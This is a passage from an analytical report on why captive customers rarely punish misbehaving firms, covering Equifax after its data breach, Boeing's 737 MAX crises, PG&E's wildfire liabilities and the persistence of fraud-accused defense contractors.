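
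One obstacle to replacing Equifax was that mortgage lenders often buy a combined credit report with data from all three bureaus, which sell information to one another to produce it. For these lenders, Experian's file supplements Equifax's rather than replacing it. A lender that used only one bureau, for example to check credit card applications, could switch more easily.

Many customers stayed but demanded security audits. Several of the company's security certifications, which some contracts required, were suspended. Equifax responded by planning to spend more than $1.25 billion extra on technology and security between 2018 and 2020. Equifax (2026) described the programme as "principally complete" and put its eventual cost at $3 billion. Regulators also wanted better security, and Equifax meant the new systems to help it sell new products, so only part of this sum can count as a reputational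 penalty. But customers who keep buying while insisting on costly safeguards are still giving the firm worse terms.

The damage to Equifax seems to have gone beyond legal costs. Its adjusted earnings per share fell by 3 per cent in 2018, and its adjusted profit margin, before interest, tax and depreciation, fell from 36.8 to 33.7 per cent, according to Equifax (2019). These figures exclude costs the company attributed directly to the breach. The main American corporate tax rate dropped from 35 to 21 per cent that year, which should have raised earnings.

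In the first quarter of 2018, Equifax reported 12 per cent more revenue from verifying people's income and employment than a year earlier, and 3 per cent less from its consumer products. Consumers who paid for these products were the group most able to punish Equifax directly. But revenue from its services to employers also fell by 3 per cent, so the breach may not explain the fall in consumer revenue.

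Executives suffered more visible consequences. The chief executive, Richard Smith, left within three weeks of the announcement, and the heads of information technology and security had already gone. Authorities also investigated share trading by some employees. These departures may make future managers more careful, but they gave the people in the company's files no way to leave. The company later grew again, partly by buying other businesses, and had revenue of about $5.7 billion in 2024.

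### What consumers gained through law

The most useful change for consumers was probably the free *credit freeze*. A freeze stops a bureau from releasing someone's file to most new lenders, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in that person's name. Bureaus could previously charge for this in many states. In January 2018 Equifax introduced a similar lock on its own reports, free for life, and later that year Congress required all three bureaus to offer free freezes. New York also required credit bureaus to register with the state's financial regulator and follow much of its cybersecurity code, as Equifax noted in its next annual report.

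A credit freeze lets people deny a bureau some sales, because the bureau can't sell a frozen file to most new lenders. But anyone who wants to borrow must lift the freeze first, and lenders keep adding to the file while it is frozen.

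## Boeing and the airlines that had to keep buying

Unlike lenders after the Equifax breach, Boeing's airline customers had a strong reason to leave. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, and regulators then grounded the model for about 20 months, so airlines could not fly planes they had paid for. Most of them stayed with Boeing anyway, and many have since ordered more planes.

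### Two safety crises

The 737 MAX is the latest version of a short-haul jet that Boeing has built since the 1960s. Airlines began flying it in 2017. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. False sensor readings set off this software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

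Boeing had promoted the MAX as an update that would not require much extra pilot training, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) recounts. This was a strong selling point for airlines whose pilots already flew the 737. If regulators had demanded more training, the MAX would have cost these airlines more to adopt, making an Airbus more attractive. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of misleading the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about the software. The cost of retraining pilots helps keep airlines with Boeing, and it may also have given Boeing a reason to mislead the FAA.

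The second crisis began on 5 January 2024, when a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA investigated Boeing's quality control and supervised the company more closely. Boeing still needs the agency's agreement to raise 737 production, according to its annual report for 2025.

### What leaving would cost

In its annual report for 2020, Boeing described itself as one of two major manufacturers of airliners with more than 100 seats. The other is Airbus. Chinese manufacturers have begun to compete with them, but few airlines outside China fly their jets.

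For an airline that needs more aircraft soon, the main drawback of leaving Boeing is delay. Airlines usually sign contracts years before delivery. At the end of September 2026, Boeing had unfilled orders for more than 6,300 airliners, over ten years' work at its 2025 rate of 600 deliveries a year (Boeing, 2026). Airbus also has a long queue and can't easily build faster. It needed to deliver 160 aircraft in December 2026 to reach its target of 870 for the year, but had never delivered more than 138 in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). An airline that left Boeing would join the back of Airbus's queue, and while it waited it would have to keep older aircraft flying, lease others or give up growth to its rivals.

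An airline such as Southwest, which flies only 737s, would also face high switching costs. It would have to qualify its pilots on Airbus aircraft, train its mechanics to maintain them, and buy new simulators and spare parts. During the changeover, which could take many years, not every crew could fly every plane. An airline that already flies both makes, such as United, could shift some orders more cheaply, but it would still have to wait for delivery.

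Buyers with signed contracts have deposits at stake. At the end of 2019, Boeing held $51.6 billion in advances and progress payments, including money from government contracts. Boeing acknowledged in its annual report for 2025 that delivery delays had given some customers the right to cancel, receive compensation or switch to other Boeing aircraft. An airline that cancels still has to find another aircraft.

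Leasing companies, which buy aircraft and rent them to airlines, have a further reason to stay with Boeing. Those that own many 737s need airlines to keep flying them, so a widespread move to Airbus would reduce the value of their fleets.

### What the airlines did

A manufacturer's *backlog* is the value of its unfilled orders. The table gives Boeing's backlog, including military orders, alongside its airliner deliveries and net profit in selected years.

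| Period | Airliners delivered | Total backlog, $ billion | Net profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 490 | 10.5 |
| 2019 | 380 | 463 | −0.6 |
| 2020 | 157 | 363 | −11.9 |
| 2024 | 348 | 521 | −11.8 |
| 2025 | 600 | 682 | 2.2 |
| January to September 2026 | 475 | 745 | −0.6 |

Boeing's backlog shrank by about a quarter between 2018 and 2020, partly because customers left. Boeing acknowledged receiving fewer new MAX orders than before the grounding. It also reported cancellations and removed orders that were too doubtful to count under accounting rules. But the pandemic hit airlines while the MAX was still grounded, and the industry was on course to lose about $118 billion in 2020. Many airlines would have cancelled or postponed orders that year even if they had trusted Boeing.

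The door-panel failure had no comparable effect on the backlog. Boeing received 279 net orders (new orders minus cancellations) in 2024, fewer than the 348 aircraft it delivered, but Boeing (2025) still reported a larger total backlog at the end of the year. Boeing (2026) reported more than 1,100 airliner orders in 2025. The company added 851 net orders in the first ten months of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Boeing livre 524 avions commerciaux sur les dix premiers mois de 2026* (2026). The leasing company Avolon ordered 140 MAX aircraft in October. Boeing had no cancellations that month and received more net orders than in any October since 1997, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les livraisons d'avions commerciaux de Boeing en baisse conséquente en octobre* (2026).

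Some of the buyers had suffered directly from Boeing's failures. Alaska Airlines, whose aircraft lost the panel, ordered 105 more of the largest MAX model in late 2025, according to Boeing. Ethiopian Airlines also ordered from Boeing in the third quarter of 2026.

These orders don't prove that the airlines were captive, because an airline might reasonably have concluded that the MAX was safe once regulators had re-examined it and let it fly again. Norwegian is a more telling case because some of its subsidiaries are suing Boeing. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports their claim that Boeing tricked them into buying the MAX by overstating its safety. Yet Boeing booked an order from the Norwegian group for 30 more MAX aircraft in the third quarter of 2025. In Hirschman's terms, Norwegian used voice by suing, while continuing to buy.

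Boeing did lose ground to Airbus. In 2018 each delivered about 800 aircraft, but in 2019 Airbus delivered 863 to Boeing's 380. By September 2026 the gap had narrowed. CAPA's *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 57 deliveries for Sep-2026* (2026) reports that Airbus had delivered 547 aircraft that year, which was 54 per cent of the two companies' combined total. But deliveries depend on production capacity as well as demand. Boeing missed its 737 target in 2026 because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Khaleej Times' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026).

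Order counts may also understate the reputational penalty. Boeing may have had to offer larger discounts to win these orders, but outsiders can't tell because airlines and manufacturers keep their agreed prices confidential.

### Where the losses came from

Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, including a total of $24.4 billion in 2019, 2020 and 2024. Departing customers, compensation owed to airlines and limits set by regulators could all have contributed, but only the departure of customers is clearly a reputational penalty.

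The grounding caused most of the financial damage to Boeing in 2019. Boeing delivered no MAX aircraft from April to December, and its revenue from airliners fell by $25.2 billion, or 44 per cent. About $8.3 billion of the fall was compensation to airlines, which Boeing subtracts from revenue. Most of the remaining $17 billion was lost revenue from aircraft it could not deliver. Boeing (2020) also expected about $4 billion in extra costs from halting production and restarting it slowly.

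The $8.3 billion, net of insurance, covered disruption to airlines and late deliveries. Boeing's *Segment and Revenue Information* shows another $443 million recorded for MAX customers in 2024. Payments owed under existing contracts are closer to damages than to a reputational penalty, because an airline could claim them whether or not it still trusted Boeing. However, Boeing's description also covers "concessions and other considerations". If these included discounts on future aircraft to keep customers from leaving, those discounts would be a reputational penalty.

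Lost orders can explain little of Boeing's 2019 loss, because airlines order years ahead. A customer that stopped ordering after the crashes would have reduced deliveries mainly in later years, when other problems made the effect hard to isolate. In 2020 a $6.5 billion charge on the 777X, a delayed long-haul jet, accounted for about half of Boeing's operating loss. In 2024 Boeing slowed 737 production to improve quality, and a 53-day strike halted most of its airliner production.

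A record backlog did not make Boeing's airliner business profitable. The division lost $7.1 billion in 2025, and Boeing made a profit overall partly because it sold a software business, according to Air Data News' *Boeing returns to profit in 2025 as revenues rise and losses narrow*. Boeing agrees on aircraft prices years in advance, and they rise only by a formula, so it can't easily pass higher costs on to the airlines waiting for planes.

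Lenders also kept financing Boeing. Its debt rose from $13.8 billion at the end of 2018 to $63.6 billion two years later, and its annual interest bill rose from $475 million to $2.2 billion. Interest therefore increased from about 3.8 to 4.7 per cent of average debt. Lenders seem to have demanded somewhat worse terms, though the pandemic also gave them a reason to.

### Passengers and investors

Passengers can make Boeing's aircraft less valuable to airlines by refusing to board them, but evidence from earlier crashes suggests that few do so for long. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a co-author found little sign that travellers avoided the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in the year after one crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people. Barnett and other colleagues found that bookings fell sharply after another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, but largely recovered within about two months.

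Passenger numbers don't reliably show whether people avoided the MAX after it returned, because American regulators cleared it in late 2020, when the pandemic had cut air travel by more than 60 per cent. Later orders are indirect evidence that not many did, since airlines would have little use for an aircraft that many passengers refused to fly. Southwest and United, which know how well their MAX flights sell, took 17 more of the aircraft in October 2026.

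In the 1980s the economist Andrew Chalk found that aircraft manufacturers lost market value after crashes in which suspicion fell on the aircraft itself. Event studies that did not separate crashes by cause found little effect on manufacturers. Chalk's result suggests that investors punish unsafe design, but they may have been expecting legal costs as well as lost sales. A suspect aircraft brings lawsuits and may be grounded, as the DC-10 was for five weeks in 1979. Airlines also had more choice then. Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed all made large twin-aisle jets in 1979, but Lockheed left the airliner business in the 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

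### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and immediately suspended the case under a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors drop the charges once the firm has paid and reformed. Boeing recorded a $744 million cost for the agreement.

The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024, two days after the panel came off the Alaska Airlines jet. That May, the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, as the families' lawyer Paul Cassell recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

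In May 2025, after a change of administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor, who had earlier written that Boeing's offence might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history, thought the deal did too little to hold the company accountable. He still dismissed the charge in November because he believed he had no power to refuse.

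An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The new deal and the $744 million from 2021 add up to about $1.9 billion, less than a quarter of what Boeing set aside for its airline customers in 2019 alone.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results. Relatives of people killed in the Ethiopian crash have taken their claims for damages to trial, and a third federal jury in Illinois was due to hear one in August 2026 (Wood, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*, 2026). Shareholders have had less success. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group over statements Boeing made about safety before the door-panel failure (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). A Delaware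 court also dismissed a suit to hold current and former directors and officers responsible (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

### Who made Boeing pay?

Boeing suffered serious consequences. It went six years without an annual profit, lost two chief executives and fell behind Airbus, its only large rival. After Boeing's 2020 results, trade analysts at AirInsight predicted that Airbus would probably lead the market until the end of the decade, and Airbus was still delivering more aircraft in 2026. A manager who had foreseen this would have had a strong reason to tell the FAA the truth.

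But most of the cost that can be traced to the crashes resulted from regulators grounding the MAX. Southwest and American Airlines kept flying it after the second crash until the FAA grounded it three days later. The grounding stopped deliveries, which entitled airlines to compensation. If regulators had let the MAX keep flying while Boeing corrected the software, Boeing would probably have avoided most of its 2019 losses. In the inequality G > p(sV + F), the grounding worked much like a very large fine F, while s, the share of future profit lost through customers' reactions, seems to have stayed fairly small.

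Customers may have had more influence on who ran the company. Boeing's board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, while the MAX was still grounded. His successor, David Calhoun, announced in March 2024 that he would leave, after airline executives complained to the board about production problems. Boeing's directors had reason to listen to complaints from a few large customers, even if those customers were unlikely to leave.

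Boeing's loss of market share is the closest thing to customers punishing it, though some airlines may have chosen Airbus only because Boeing had no aircraft to deliver. Either way, Boeing will find it hard to win them back. An airline that built up an Airbus fleet during the grounding now has Airbus-trained pilots, simulators and spare parts, so it would face the same costs in returning to Boeing that other airlines face in leaving it.

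## Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility its customers could not leave

A household in northern California that has lost faith in Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) usually can't switch to another company, because PG&E owns the only wires on the street. Even an airline that gives up on Boeing has more choice, since it can wait for planes from Airbus. PG&E serves an area with about 16 million people. Since 1997 it has been convicted over a wildfire, a gas explosion and a second wildfire, which killed 85 people. Customers stayed because they had little choice, and they have since paid for part of the damage.

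### How a regulated monopoly earns its money

A second set of power lines beside the first would make electricity cost much more with little improvement in service, so American states usually let one company run the wires in each area. In return, the company must serve everyone there who asks, and a state commission sets its prices. The California Public Utilities Commission, whose five members the governor appoints, regulates PG&E.

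The commission starts from the utility's costs. In simplified form, the revenue it lets a utility collect in a year is

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (r × B)

where B is the money invested in lines, pipes and other equipment, less past depreciation, and r is the return allowed to the lenders and shareholders who supplied it. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on trimming trees. It can recover the $100 million but earns nothing on top. If it spends the same sum on new lines, half of it shareholders' money, and the commission allows shareholders 10 per cent, they also earn about $5 million in the first year.

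Shareholders therefore gain more from construction than from maintenance. PG&E wants to bury 5,000 miles of power lines for about $16 billion, which would add about $9 a month to the average bill, according to CBS News' *Proposed SB 884 implementation would reduce undergrounding of powerlines, PG&E says*. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, argues that insulated overhead lines would cost a fifth as much. Neglecting maintenance can also raise profits for a while, because the commission approves budgets years ahead and a utility that underspends can keep the difference until the next review.

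In the inequality G > p(sV + F), s is close to zero for such a firm, so only the legal cost F is left to deter it. But a utility may be able to recover part of that cost from its customers. Let F include damages as well as fines, and let customers bear a share k of it. Misconduct then pays when

G > p(1 − k)F

If customers bear half of F, it has to be twice as large to deter the firm. In the earlier example of the electroplating company, F would rise from about 167 to 333. Regulators generally don't let a utility charge customers for fines, so k depends mainly on who pays the damages.

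### Two disasters and two small fines

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. A federal jury convicted the company in 2016 of five counts of violating pipeline safety rules and one of obstructing an investigation. Prosecutors had sought a fine of $562 million but dropped the allegations that would have allowed it, which left the judge with a maximum of $3 million, KQED reported. He imposed the maximum, along with five years' probation, 10,000 hours of community service and an order to advertise the company's violations on television.

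State regulators imposed a far heavier penalty on PG&E, $1.6 billion (Insurance Journal, 2017). More than half of it was pipeline safety work that shareholders had to fund.

PG&E was still on probation in November 2018 when one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. KQED reported that it agreed to pay the maximum fine of about $3.48 million, $500,000 towards the investigation, and up to $15 million to supply local people with water. At its 2026 rate of revenue, PG&E takes in $3.48 million in a little over an hour.

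PG&E had already been convicted over a wildfire in 1997, when a county jury found it guilty of causing a fire that burned a dozen homes (Los Angeles Times, 2020).

### What the bankruptcy cost, and whom

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting claims of more than $30 billion from the fires of 2017 and 2018. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company keeps operating while a court settles what its creditors will get, so PG&E kept supplying electricity and customers kept paying their bills.

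The company agreed to pay $11 billion to insurers and others holding insurers' claims, $1 billion to local governments and other public bodies, and $13.5 billion to a trust for victims of its fires. The insurers received cash, but half of the victims' settlement was in PG&E shares. The trust then owned more than a fifth of the company, so if PG&E had started another disastrous fire before the trust sold its shares, the earlier victims would have lost money too. By 2024 the trust was paying about 70 per cent of what it judged each claim to be worth.

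Shareholders lost heavily. The shares traded at about $70 before the fires of October 2017 and below $10 in January 2019. PG&E nearly quadrupled its share count by issuing new shares to leave bankruptcy in July 2020. The price was $12.85 in late October 2026, according to T&D World's *PG&E's Poppe Floats Gas Business Spin Scenario*. Someone who had held shares since before the fires had lost more than 80 per cent and received hardly any dividends. PG&E also replaced most of its directors in 2019 and again in 2020, and its chief executive left shortly before the bankruptcy filing.

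PG&E's losses, which were much larger relative to the firm's value than Equifax's, are a good reason to doubt that captive customers make a firm immune to punishment. But almost all of the losses came from liability for the fires, and hardly any from customers leaving. Shareholders suffered because California's law on fire damage is unusually strict. A company with equally captive customers under a milder law might have lost very little.

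### Who pays for the next fire

In California a utility is liable for wildfire damage caused by its equipment even if it behaved reasonably. Courts reached this rule by comparing utilities with public agencies, which can spread such costs over everyone who benefits from the service. But the state utilities commission lets a utility charge customers for the damage only if the utility acted prudently, so shareholders may have to pay.

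In 2019, with PG&E in bankruptcy, the state created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion to keep the utilities solvent after large fires. Customers and shareholders each supply half. Legislators added $18 billion in 2025, again divided equally, as Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026) describes. For a large fire that a utility causes, the money now moves roughly as follows:

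1. Insurers pay their policyholders and then claim the money back from the utility.
2. The utility covers about the first $1 billion of the year's claims from insurance or reserves, which customers largely fund through their bills.
3. The wildfire fund pays the claims above that amount, for as long as it has money.
4. The commission decides whether the utility acted prudently. If it did, shareholders owe the fund nothing. If it didn't, they must repay the fund, usually up to a cap.
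5. If the fund runs out, the utility may end up in bankruptcy again, with the victims among its creditors.

The cap on what a utility owes can be low compared with the damage. Investigators blame a Southern California Edison line for the Eaton fire of January 2025, but the utility would owe at most $4.3 billion of damage estimated in the tens of billions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026).

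PG&E's test case concerns the 2019 Kincade Fire and the 2021 Dixie Fire. A proposed decision in November 2026 rejected consumer advocates' claims that the company had been negligent. If the commission adopts it, customers will pay $1.7 billion on top of what the wildfire fund has already paid (Van Derbeken, *Ratepayers on the hook for $1.7 billion unpaid bill*). PG&E had earlier paid $55 million in a settlement that ended the criminal case over Kincade.

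The law gives shareholders some reason to prevent fires, since they can still lose billions if the commission finds the utility imprudent. But a utility that expects the commission to find it prudent has much less to fear, and customers pay for the fund whatever the commission decides.

### Lenders can leave, and customers pay the interest

Of all the parties that deal with PG&E, lenders can leave most easily, and they have offered it worse terms. The company's credit rating is still below investment grade, the minimum that many cautious investors require. It paid $2.4 billion in interest in the first nine months of 2026.

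Customers also pay part of this extra cost. Mark Toney, who runs The Utility Reform Network, pointed out in KTVU's *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse* that "ratepayers do pay the interest". Shareholders bear some of it too, because PG&E can't recover all its interest through rates.

It is also doubtful that lenders are reacting to PG&E's conduct. The rating agency Fitch lowered its outlook for the company in September 2026, after legislators failed to agree on what Fitch called "a more durable solution to socialize wildfire liabilities", meaning to spread them over more people (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*). PG&E could therefore reassure its lenders either by preventing fires or by persuading the state to make others pay for them.

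Shareholders seem to have similar worries. PG&E's shares fell more than 18 per cent on 31 August 2026, according to T&D World's *California Compromise on Wildfire Reform Leaves PG&E, Edison More Exposed*. They fell on the news that Governor Gavin Newsom had given up a plan to reduce what utilities owe after fires and accepted a narrower bill, which then died without a vote. PG&E responded by postponing $2 billion of investment planned for 2027 and warned that it might connect new housing more slowly. A company that provides an essential service can put pressure on legislators in this way, although higher borrowing costs are also an ordinary reason to invest less.

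### Rates and profits since the bankruptcy

PG&E raised its rates by nearly 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Davis Vanguard's *Senate Energy Committee Blocks PG&E Breakup Bill* (2026), which gives the critics' side. PG&E says it has cut electricity rates five times since January 2024, leaving a typical monthly bill about $25 lower than two years earlier. Fuel, new equipment and support for poorer households also affect rates, so wildfires explain only part of the rise.

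In November 2026 the commission allowed PG&E to bill customers another $2.2 billion, including $456 million of costs the commission had not yet examined. PG&E would have to refund any part the commission later found unreasonable. Electricity rates were due to rise 2.2 per cent in January 2027, according to CBS News' *PG&E electricity rates to rise 2.2% on January 1*.

PG&E is profitable again. PG&E (2026) reported that its revenue rose to $19.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $18.1 billion a year earlier, and its profit per share rose from $0.89 to $1.06. Third-quarter profit fell from $823 million to $749 million, partly because the commission had lowered the return it allows shareholders, a decision that reduced PG&E's income more visibly than anything its customers did.

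### Partial exits

Californians can buy their electricity from someone else while still using PG&E's wires. A 2002 law lets cities and counties buy power for their residents, and such programmes now serve a large share of homes in PG&E's territory. The first began in Marin County in May 2010, four months before the San Bruno explosion. It attracted people who wanted cleaner power and local control, so its growth is weak evidence that PG&E lost customers because of its reputation.

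PG&E also loses little money when customers leave this way. It generally sells power for what it paid, without a profit, and earns its return on the lines and other equipment it owns. It still delivers electricity to the customers who leave, and charges them a fee towards contracts it had signed on their behalf. Even so, PG&E spent about $46 million in 2010 on a ballot measure that would have required local governments to win a two-thirds vote before starting or expanding public power services. Voters rejected it.

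Rooftop solar panels let a household buy less electricity, but most owners still need the grid at night. Since April 2023, new owners have received roughly 75 per cent less than before for the power they send to the grid. Most customers now also pay a fixed charge of about $24 a month, however little electricity they use. There is a case for both changes, since the grid costs money even when a solar home draws nothing from it, and other customers would otherwise pay more. But the changes also make it less worthwhile for a household to partly leave the utility.

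San Francisco has tried to leave PG&E altogether by buying the local grid. PG&E refused the $2.5 billion the city offered in 2019, and in 2021 the city asked the commission to set a fair price. State Senator Scott Wiener says the valuation was supposed to take 18 months and blames the delay on hundreds of filings by PG&E. The company denies this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco lawmakers announce plan to 'break up' with PG&E* (2026).

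By July 2026, San Francisco valued the grid at about $3.5 billion (Khalid 2026, *San Francisco moving closer to buying PG&E assets in the city*). In October, PG&E put the cost of a takeover at $22.5 billion, more than six times as much, including billions for separating the city's network from the rest (KQED, *San Francisco's Breakup With PG&E Could Cost $22.5 Billion, Utility Tells State*). Some separation cost is unavoidable, but the city has an interest in a low figure and PG&E in a high one. At PG&E's price, leaving would cost about $27,000 per resident.

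### Why the state did not take over

The bankruptcy gave California its best chance to change PG&E's owner. Governor Gavin Newsom threatened a state takeover in late 2019, and in 2020 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to turn the company into a statewide public utility. The bill never received a hearing. In March 2020 Newsom accepted PG&E's own restructuring plan in return for a new board, closer supervision and a process by which the state could eventually revoke the company's licence.

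Time pressure favoured the existing company, because PG&E needed the bankruptcy court to approve its restructuring plan by 30 June 2020 to join the wildfire fund, and victims were waiting for their money. A public buyer would have had to raise tens of billions of dollars, and would then have owned the same ageing lines and been liable for the fires they caused. Public ownership would have removed the shareholders' return from customers' bills and given voters more control, but it would not by itself have made the lines safer.

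Wiener tried again in 2026 with a bill to make it easier for cities to buy their local grids. It passed one Senate committee but failed in a second that April, after PG&E and its union campaigned against it. To leave PG&E, customers first had to win in the legislature, where the company was better organised than they were.

### Did PG&E become safer?

William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation, thought the sentence had failed. When the probation ended in January 2022, he called the company "a continuing menace to California". By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during its five years on probation, killing 113 people. Most of those deaths came before the bankruptcy, so the total is weak evidence about the new management. But the Dixie Fire burned nearly a million acres in 2021, a year after PG&E got a new board.

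The evidence since then is more encouraging. In July 2021 PG&E began adjusting power lines in dangerous areas to switch off within a tenth of a second if something touches them. It reported about two-thirds fewer ignitions on those lines in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020. These are the company's own figures and weather affects them, but the drop is large and the new settings could plausibly have caused it. In July 2026 regulatory staff were still proposing a $22 million penalty over the 2022 Mosquito Fire, though PG&E says that fire has no official cause.

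The new settings came after the bankruptcy, the change of management and years of supervision by a judge and regulators, so it is hard to say which of these mattered most. Customers leaving probably did not cause the improvement, since so few could. The improvement also has a drawback for customers, because a branch that brushes a line can now cut off the power to a whole neighbourhood.

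## Defense contractors and the government as a dependent buyer

The US Department of Defense's largest suppliers have long records of fraud cases and keep winning contracts, even though the department has far more power over them than a household has over PG&E. It is often the only American buyer of a weapon, and it can audit the maker's accounts. It can also take away most of a contractor's income on its own, and it belongs to a government that can prosecute fraud.

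### Why the Pentagon may have to stay

Mergers have removed many of the government's alternative suppliers. A Pentagon review in 2022 counted five prime contractors (firms that contract directly with the government) in aerospace and defence, down from 51 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3. In the early 1990s, for example, Hughes and Raytheon both made the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, and competed for a share of the orders. Raytheon bought Hughes's defence business in 1997 and has been the only manufacturer since.

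Once a weapon is in service, its maker may be the only firm able to maintain it. The Pentagon did not buy the full technical data for the F-35 fighter, so it depends on Lockheed Martin and its partners for much of its upkeep. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, said in 2023 that this approach created "a perpetual monopoly". Leaving Lockheed would mean replacing hundreds of aircraft, and no other American company has a stealth fighter in production.

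The officials who buy weapons have their own reasons to stay with a dishonest supplier. If their office needs 200 missiles by spring, they will have to answer for a late delivery, while the benefit of punishing the supplier is spread over the whole government and many years.

### Suspension and debarment

The government formally drops a supplier by banning it. *Suspension* is a temporary ban during an investigation or court case and requires only "adequate evidence" of misconduct. It normally ends within 12 months, or 18 if the Justice Department asks for more time, unless legal proceedings have begun. *Debarment* generally lasts up to three years and requires stronger proof, such as a conviction. Both apply across the federal government.

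Each agency has an official who decides whether to ban a supplier, and the army, navy and air force each have their own. Under procurement rules, these officials may impose a ban only to protect the government from untrustworthy suppliers, not to punish them. A firm that replaces its managers and accepts outside monitoring can therefore argue that a ban is no longer needed, even if a court has convicted it. These reforms may protect the government from further fraud by the same firm, but they do less to deter other firms.

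A ban applies to new contracts, and agencies can let existing ones continue. The head of an agency can also waive the ban for a compelling reason. The Pentagon's rules give examples, including an urgent need or a product that only the banned firm can supply. This makes waivers easiest to justify for the firms that are hardest to replace. *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019), a study by two Air Force investigators at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that bans are not a real option for the 100 largest contractors.

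The Pentagon debarred 222 contractors and suspended 246 in the six months to September 1986, but bans on large firms have often been brief or narrow. The government suspended and reinstated General Dynamics, then the largest defence contractor, twice within a year in the mid-1980s, as Riley recounts in *A Billion Dollar Boondoggle*. On the day one suspension ended, the company received new contracts worth $892.2 million, according to McLaughlin and Rowe. They also describe a 1989 debarment of Boeing's Washington office, which supplied no goods or services to the government.

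A ban can hurt a large firm if a competitor can take over its work. In 2003 the air force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed's documents while the two were competing to launch military satellites. It suspended three Boeing units for about 20 months and moved seven launches, worth around $1 billion, to Lockheed. In 2006 the two companies combined their rocket businesses, so the air force could no longer punish one by turning to the other.

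### What happens after an accusation

Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, tested whether large contractors receive lighter penalties. They examined 249 cases of alleged fraud by 98 companies between 1983 and 1995, and measured how share prices moved around the dates of 396 press reports of investigations, indictments, suspensions and other developments.

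Share prices fell on average after such news. They fell significantly less for the 100 largest defence contractors than for the others, even after the researchers adjusted for company size, type of fraud and previous offences. The large contractors' share value and government revenue changed negligibly. Smaller contractors lost market value and then government business, and their losses were related to how much of their revenue came from the government.

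A fall in share price might only reflect expected fines, but the revenue results indicate that the government did buy less from smaller offenders. However, the top-100 ranking is based on how much a firm sells to the Pentagon, so it can't show why large sales might protect a firm. The firm may be the only maker of a weapon, or it may have political support because it employs people in many congressional districts.

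In *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied 296 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act between 2000 and 2012, and tracked the accused firms' federal contracts over the four years around each filing. The Act lets a whistleblower sue a firm on the government's behalf and receive up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The study used court filings rather than news reports because newspapers tend to report the more serious or sensational accusations.

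Agencies did not reduce their total spending with firms after an accusation, but they replaced about 14 per cent of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones, mainly for services. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's reported costs and adds a profit. If a job really costs $100 million and the agreed profit is $8 million, a contractor that invents another $5 million of costs gains $5 million. With a fixed price of $108 million, it would gain nothing by inventing costs.

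The firm now has to bear the risk that the work will cost more than expected, which is a mild reputational penalty. After an investigation ended in a settlement, agencies cut their spending with the firm by about 15 per cent. That substantial loss counts against the idea that the government never leaves a supplier. But the figure is an average over many agencies and suppliers, including sellers of ordinary services, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon would buy less from the only maker of a missile.

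Agencies may also move business for reasons unrelated to fraud. In *Choose Your Battles Wisely*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) found that companies that successfully challenged an agency over a contract later received fewer and less valuable contracts and had more of them cancelled. Some of these companies may already have been losing business, but the result suggests agencies have some freedom to drop a supplier that annoys them.

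### Do large firms just have more contracts?

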